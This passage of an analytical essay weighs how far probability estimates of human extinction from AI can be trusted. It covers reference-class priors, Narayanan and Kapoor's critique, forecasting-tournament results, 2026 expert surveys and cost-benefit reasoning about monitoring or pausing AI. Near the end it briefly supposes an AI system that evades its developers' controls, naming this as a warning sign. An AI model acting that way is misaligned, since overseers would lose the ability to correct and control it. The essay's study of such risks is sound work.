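Freitas-Groff lists about 81 past inventions that might have looked like extinction threats. Grouping together those that replaced one another leaves about nine, which gives a risk of 5%. Someone who counts the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb separately will therefore calculate a lower risk from AI than someone who counts "nuclear weapons" once, even though they agree about what happened. Estimating the number instead from the share of today's emerging technologies that look threatening gives about seven.

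The prior matters as much as the count. The table adds Laplace's rule and a prior that gives the first invention a 1% chance of killing everyone, with the same total weight as Freitas-Groff's prior.

| Prior | Before any cases | After 7 harmless cases | After 81 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Freitas-Groff's | 50% | 6.3% | 0.61% |
| 1% for the first invention | 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% |

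The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 900, and all are consistent with the record. Freitas-Groff accepts that a prior starting at 50% is probably too pessimistic and suggests treating the results as something like upper bounds. That seems right, since hardly anyone would have given the first threatening invention an even chance of ending humanity.

A short record can't rule out a very high risk either. If each invention had a 48% chance of killing everyone, we would still have a 1% chance of surviving seven of them. The observer selection effect further weakens the record as evidence. The formula also assumes that each invention carries the same risk, which people who worry about AI deny.

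### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to do this with AI because a percentage looks like the result of a measurement.

A forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases. Car insurers do this, and choosing a different set of past drivers might change their estimate by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past case is similar enough to human extinction from AI. They argue that we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

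Theory can also justify a probability, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI developers and governments will behave.

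That leaves the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that being good at predicting elections doesn't show any skill at predicting alien landings. They also argue that ordinary scoring can't detect forecasters who overestimate very small risks.

To show this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Each forecaster answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores better, we would need about a hundred million questions with a logarithmic score, or a trillion with the squared-gap score from the railway example.

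The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly there. If the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster gives is ε, the average difference in score is of the order of ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the squared gap. Luck adds a variance of about 0.1 per question, which shrinks only slowly as questions accumulate. The number of questions needed is then roughly

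1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the squared gap

when ε is 0.01.

This overstates the difficulty, because most of the luck comes from giving the forecasters different questions, and in a tournament everyone answers the same ones. The number of questions needed then falls to roughly 100,000 with either score, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. Somebody could ask that many questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling the error "empirically undetectable". But a forecaster who passed such a test would have shown skill at predicting rare events in general, and we would still have to judge whether that skill extends to AI.

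Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because many people go into AI research believing that AI can change the world. The logarithmic score also infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on these numbers, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept.

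### Replies to the critics

A reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they know this. They reply, in effect, that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to prove the case for it, but that doesn't show that the risk is small.

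People who defend probabilities often argue that words are vaguer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control very soon. One reader might take this to mean 1% and another 30%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mocks people who "just make up a number", and quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Hubinger may have no better grounds than Christiano, but we know what he is claiming.

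Stating a number can also expose a contradiction that a word like "negligible" can hide. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and that such an attack would raise their estimate to one in 1,000. These three figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in 1,000 is already one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate.

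A change in a forecast can be useful even if the probability itself is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. But wars have many precedents, and that question took only weeks to settle. It's less clear how to interpret a rise from 3% to 6% in the estimated chance of extinction by 2100.

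Some people also misunderstand a number once they have it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, put them in teams and paid them to explain their forecasts and persuade one another. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

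| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |

Most of this disagreement was about harm. In a later survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters' rose from 0.225% to 1%. This assumption narrowed the gap between the two groups only from about ninefold to sixfold.

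Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower risks than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction, and the top fifth of experts had 0.24%. This may not mean that the low forecasts are better, because the superforecasters did well mainly at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

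The experts may not be typical of their fields either. According to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most interested in the subject.

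Few participants changed their minds after four months of paid argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

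The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, at 40% and 30% respectively. So the sceptics thought AI could do harm, but mostly expected any disaster to take longer.

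How a question is asked can change the answer. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One commenter suspects that the examples shown with the question had more effect than the format. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but someone should test this before relying on the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

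### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
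|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

We can treat the two groups as rival models of AI progress and compare them with likelihood ratios. Each of the four results favours the experts by between two and four to one. We can't simply multiply the ratios, because the same fast-improving technology drove all four results. Todd (2026) scored a later 18-month period in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found a similar outcome: superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

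This is a good reason to prefer the experts on how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to prefer them on extinction, because their estimates still differed sixfold from the superforecasters' when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive. Across all 38 questions, neither group was clearly more accurate. The experts were less accurate on green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change.

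The institute found no correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and how much long-term risk they predicted. So nobody can yet use accuracy scores to choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030.

### What experts said in 2026

A newer survey separates the speed of AI progress from the harm it might do. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to estimate the chance that AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

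| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' figure for 2050 was 2% when they were given no scenario. The tournament's experts had said 5% in 2022. The figure was lower even though AI had progressed faster than the tournament's experts expected, but the two groups contain different people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The panel also answered months before METR's report on Anthropic.

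Experts and superforecasters mostly agree about smaller disasters. The experts gave a median probability of 62%, and the superforecasters 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. They disagree about extinction partly because it requires much more to go wrong. Some tournament participants doubted that an AI system would track down and kill people in remote places.

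AI systems now make such forecasts too. The institute runs a dashboard where several models update their estimates of catastrophic risk weekly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly their skill declines on unusual ones. For now, a model's estimate of extinction risk has the same weakness as a superforecaster's.

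### Acting without a reliable number

A government can't wait until 2100 to decide what to do. Suppose it is considering two measures. Monitoring AI companies would cost $1 billion and remove 1% of the risk of extinction. A long pause in AI development would cost $1 trillion and remove 10% of it. The government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million and ignores future generations. Here is what each measure would be worth at the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range (the costs and effects are made up):

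| Measure | Cost | Value if the risk is 1 in 10,000 | Value if the risk is 1 in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $1 billion | $8 billion | $13 trillion |
| Pause | $1 trillion | $80 billion | $133 trillion |

The government could use a single number, which would let it compare AI with other risks and calculate what any measure is worth, but it would have to accept all the judgments behind that number. The pause is worth $32 trillion with Freitas-Groff's ordinary average of about 4%, and seems a bargain, but only $240 billion with the geometric mean of 0.03%, and seems a waste of money. A minister who saw only one of these figures wouldn't know that the choice of average determined whether the pause seemed worth its cost.

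A single number can also leave unclear how people are assumed to respond to the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of a large asteroid that we would certainly deflect. The chance that it kills us is about zero only because we would deflect it, so the low chance is no reason to cancel the deflection. An estimate of AI risk likewise needs to state whether it assumes that companies and governments will respond.

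Using the whole range avoids some of this. Monitoring is worth its cost at both ends of the range, so the government can go ahead without a better estimate. The pause is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1 in 800, or 0.125%. Deciding whether the risk is above that threshold is easier than estimating the risk itself, though people still disagree about it. Both medians from the tournament are above the threshold, but the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers put the risk below it, at 0.088%.

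Freitas-Groff's range is of limited use because its ends come from different ways of combining the classes, and the true risk could easily lie outside them. The effect of the pause is also uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would increase the risk, and if they're right, the pause isn't worth a trillion dollars however likely extinction is. For the more expensive measures, finding out whether they work may be more useful than further refining the estimate of extinction risk.

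Ranking scenarios requires less than either of these. The 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. That ratio would be the same even if both probabilities were ten times too high. A government that accepted the ratio would have a reason to prepare for rapid progress first. But it couldn't tell from a ranking alone whether the most dangerous scenario is dangerous enough to justify the cost of preventing it, or whether the money would do more good in hospitals.

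People can also disagree about how risks rank. Hadshar compares the tournament's results with earlier estimates by Ord, who used a broader definition of catastrophe. Ord and the superforecasters both ranked AI first, but Ord ranked engineered diseases well above nuclear war (3.3% against 0.1%), while the superforecasters ranked nuclear war higher (0.074% against 0.01%).

The remaining option is to look for measures that are worthwhile across the range. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. In the example, monitoring would meet their standard if it also caught ordinary faults and fraud. This option needs the least agreement about probability, and people who disagree about the risk often agree about what to do next. Asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing extinction risks, both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share, although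 their estimates of the risk differed eightfold. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, a position that doesn't require an exact probability.

However, measures that suit everyone tend to be cheap and mild. If the risk is 1 in 6, monitoring would reduce it only from about 16.7% to 16.5%. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also suggested that policies should be good enough if the risk is high. A government can meet part of this objection by preparing stronger measures and deciding what evidence would lead it to use them, such as a serious accident or a system that evades its developers' controls. This works only if the evidence appears early enough to act on.

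### When to state a number

A forecaster should state a number when a decision depends on multiplying it by something, as in calculating the value of the pause. The forecaster should also state the reference classes and weights behind it, the range other reasonable choices would give, and the assumptions about arrival and people's response. "About 4% within 50 years of AGI, mostly from the comparison with new species, or 0.03% with a different average" is clumsy, but a reader can check it and disagree with a particular part.

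If a forecaster can't supply these details, a bare "4%" is likely to mislead, because readers will assume it rests on past data, as an insurer's figure would. A better option is to give the threshold at which the decision would change and explain why the risk seems to be above or below it. For the pause, the question is whether the risk is above 1 in 800. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 10% agree that it is, so they can stop arguing about the probability and ask whether a pause would work.
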